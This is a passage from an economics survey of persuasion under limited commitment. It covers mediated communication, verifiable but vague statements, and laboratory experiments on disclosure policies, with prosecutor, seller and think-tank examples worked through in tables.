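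The guarantee also depends on the sender always being able to run a test. If there is a probability ν₀ that the prosecutor cannot investigate, she has nothing to show in those cases. The judge must acquit when he sees nothing, because otherwise she would always stay silent. At most a share 1 − ν₀ of guilty defendants is then convicted, so her conviction rate cannot exceed 0.6(1 − ν₀). This loss grows gradually with ν₀, unlike the loss from a replaceable report.

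### A mediator who cannot check the sender's report

The sender might try to restore commitment by letting someone else control the messages. Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study a mediator who wants to help the sender and can commit to a rule for turning her reports into messages, possibly at random. The mediator cannot observe the state, so the sender must be willing to report it truthfully.

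For the prosecutor, this means that reports of guilt and innocence must lead to conviction equally often. The judge then never convicts, as in cheap talk, so the mediator doesn't help the prosecutor. More generally, *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) finds that when the receiver has two actions, a mediator cannot raise either player's equilibrium payoff.

With more actions, the mediator can sometimes help. Corrao and Dai consider an online seller whose product suits either designers or gamers. Two designers and one gamer see the same message. Designers buy if the probability that the product suits gamers is at most 2/3, and the gamer buys if it is at least 1/3. So the seller makes two sales when this probability is below 1/3, three when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one when it is higher.

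Suppose the prior probability that the product suits gamers is 1/6. With no information, the seller makes two sales, and cheap talk cannot do better. With full commitment or fixed message frequencies, she can move the buyers' belief to 0 or 1/3 with equal probability and make 2.5 sales on average. A mediating platform can achieve 2.25 with these messages:

| Seller's report | "Suits designers" (2 sales) | "Unclear" (3 sales) | "Suits gamers" (1 sale) | Average sales |
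|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product suits designers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Product suits gamers | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 2.25 |

The seller is indifferent between the two reports, so she is willing to tell the truth. After "unclear", buyers believe that the product suits gamers with probability exactly 1/3. The platform must sometimes announce that the product suits gamers, and the seller then loses two designers' purchases. Without that risk, she would always report that it suits gamers.

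Corrao and Dai show that truthful reporting requires the sender's payoff to have zero covariance with the receiver's posterior probability of each state. Cheap talk is more restrictive because every message must give her the same payoff. With two states, a mediator cannot help a sender whose payoff never falls as the receiver becomes more confident of one particular state, because the covariance would be positive unless every message gave her the same payoff.

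Corrao and Dai's Theorem 2 states that the mediator can secure the full-commitment payoff only if cheap talk can. Suppose a mediator's rule leads to payoffs v_i with probabilities τ_i, and the payoffs are not all equal. For a small ε > 0, change each probability to

τ_i [1 + ε(v_i − E[v])].

The new probabilities still add up to one, and because the covariance between payoffs and beliefs is zero, the average belief is still the prior. A sender with full commitment could therefore produce the new distribution, and her expected payoff would be higher than under the mediator's rule by ε times the variance of v. So the mediator's rule gives her less than full commitment would, unless every message gives her the same payoff, in which case cheap talk would do equally well.

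The think tank that prefers reform 2 gets 1 from cheap talk and 5/3 when its message frequencies are fixed. The theorem implies that it cannot get 5/3 through a mediator, and in fact it cannot get more than 1 that way. The think tank is therefore better off letting the lawmaker count its recommendations than hiring a mediator who relies on its word.

### Vague but true statements

In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), the sender knows the state and can be vague about it but cannot lie. Her statement is a set of states that must include the actual one, and she can add any others.

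With only two states, the prosecutor can say "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, "innocent" when he is innocent, and "guilty or innocent" in either case. If the vague statement ever led to conviction, she would make it about every innocent defendant. At most 30 percent of the defendants she described this way would then be guilty, so the judge would acquit them. The judge therefore convicts only when she proves guilt, and her payoff is 0.3. This is more than she gets from cheap talk but half of what she gets with full commitment.

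Titova and Zhang prove that the sender can reach her full-commitment payoff if and only if some best full-commitment outcome satisfies two conditions:

- The state alone determines the receiver's action.
- In every state, the sender gets at least as much as she would by proving that state.

The prosecutor's best outcome meets the second condition but not the first, because the judge convicts only some of the innocent.

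The prosecutor can meet both if guilt comes in degrees. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, an earlier version of the paper, Titova (2022) supposes that guilt is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and that the judge wants to convict anyone who is at least 70 percent guilty. The prosecutor says "at least 40 percent guilty" when this is true, and "at most 40 percent guilty" otherwise. Half of the defendants in the first group are at least 70 percent guilty, so the judge is willing to convict them all. The prosecutor gets a conviction rate of 0.6 without commitment because she cannot truthfully put a less guilty defendant in the first group.

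Titova and Zhang show that this works whenever the receiver has two actions and the state varies continuously. With finitely many states, the prior probability of each state must be small, because the sender may have to give up persuading the receiver in the one state where she would have randomised. With more than two actions, the second condition can fail because the sender would rather prove the state than have it pooled with worse ones.

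The table gives the best equilibrium payoff for the prosecutor and for the sender who wants actions 0, 2 and 3, assuming that the receiver accepts proof.

| | Prosecutor (prior 0.3) | Sender with actions 0, 2, 3 (prior 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment or fixed frequencies | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Report independent with probability 0.55 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Public test, then zero or one private test | 0.6 | Below 1.2 |
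| Vague but true statements | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mediator or cheap talk | 0 | 0 |

A 45 percent chance of interference badly hurts the prosecutor but doesn't affect the other sender, who can keep her full payoff as long as the report is independent at least half the time. Private tests hurt the other sender but not the prosecutor. So we cannot rank these failures in general by how much they hurt the sender.

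### Evidence from the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested some of these ideas with human subjects. In their experiment, the state is high or low, and the receiver tries to guess it. The sender earns a positive payoff only if the receiver guesses "high", which he would not do without information. Each round has three stages:

1. **Commitment.** The sender chooses a disclosure policy, which the receiver sees.
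2. **Revision.** The sender learns the state and can secretly choose a different policy.
3. **Guessing.** The receiver gets a message and makes a guess. The message comes from the first policy with a known probability and from the revised one otherwise.

The treatments vary this probability, which plays the same role as χ in the model of a replaceable report, and whether messages are verifiable. The sender can choose "high", "low" or a blank message. When messages are unverifiable, she can send any of the three in either state. When they are verifiable, she cannot send "high" in the low state or "low" in the high state, but she can always send the blank.

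Fréchette and colleagues measure communication by the correlation between the state and the receiver's guess. They also calculate what this correlation would be if the receiver used Bayes' rule perfectly, which separates the sender's behaviour from the receiver's mistakes.

In theory, greater commitment should make unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so. With the prior and payoffs of the prosecutor's trial, for example, the predicted correlation between guilt and conviction would be:

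| Probability that the sender is bound | Unverifiable messages | Verifiable messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

These figures assume that an indifferent sender tells the truth about a guilty defendant. When messages are verifiable and she is unlikely to be bound, the judge takes a blank message as a sign of innocence, so he learns the state exactly. A sender who is bound can instead promise to send the blank message for every guilty defendant and some innocent ones, which makes that message persuasive. With full commitment, verifiability should make no difference.

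The subjects' behaviour changed in the predicted directions. On average, senders revealed more in the commitment stage than in the revision stage when messages were unverifiable, and less when messages were verifiable. Receivers paid more attention to the announced policy when it was more likely to produce the message. As commitment increased, senders conveyed more information with unverifiable messages and less with verifiable ones.

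However, senders did not reveal the amounts of information that the theory predicted. With weak commitment, they revealed too little when messages were verifiable and too much when they were not, as in earlier experiments. With strong commitment, both errors reversed. As a result, verifiable messages conveyed more information than unverifiable ones even under full commitment, where the theory predicts no difference.

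Neither an aversion to lying nor mistakes in applying Bayes' rule could account for this pattern. Fréchette and colleagues instead suggest that some senders are "commitment blind", meaning they act as if they could not commit even when they can. With unverifiable messages, such a sender always says "high", which tells the receiver nothing. If messages are verifiable, she proves the high state whenever she can, so the receiver always learns the state. The treatments with partial commitment show the same person's choices with and without commitment, and one group of senders did behave this way. A statistical model that allows for errors by both players explains a considerable part of the gap.

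Other experiments have made the sender's task easier. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Nguyen (2017) let senders choose from a short menu of policies, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved. Aristidou and coauthors (2019) built some features of the equilibrium into the task and found that senders' strategies were close to equilibrium on average. These results suggest that people may find it harder to design a persuasive policy than to recognise one.

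Fréchette and colleagues' experiment does not test Lin and Liu's assumption about message frequencies, because a sender who revises her policy can send the persuasive message as often as she likes. An experimenter could test that assumption by showing receivers how often the sender used each message but not her policy. The sender's payoff would also have to depend on the state, as the car seller's and the school's do.
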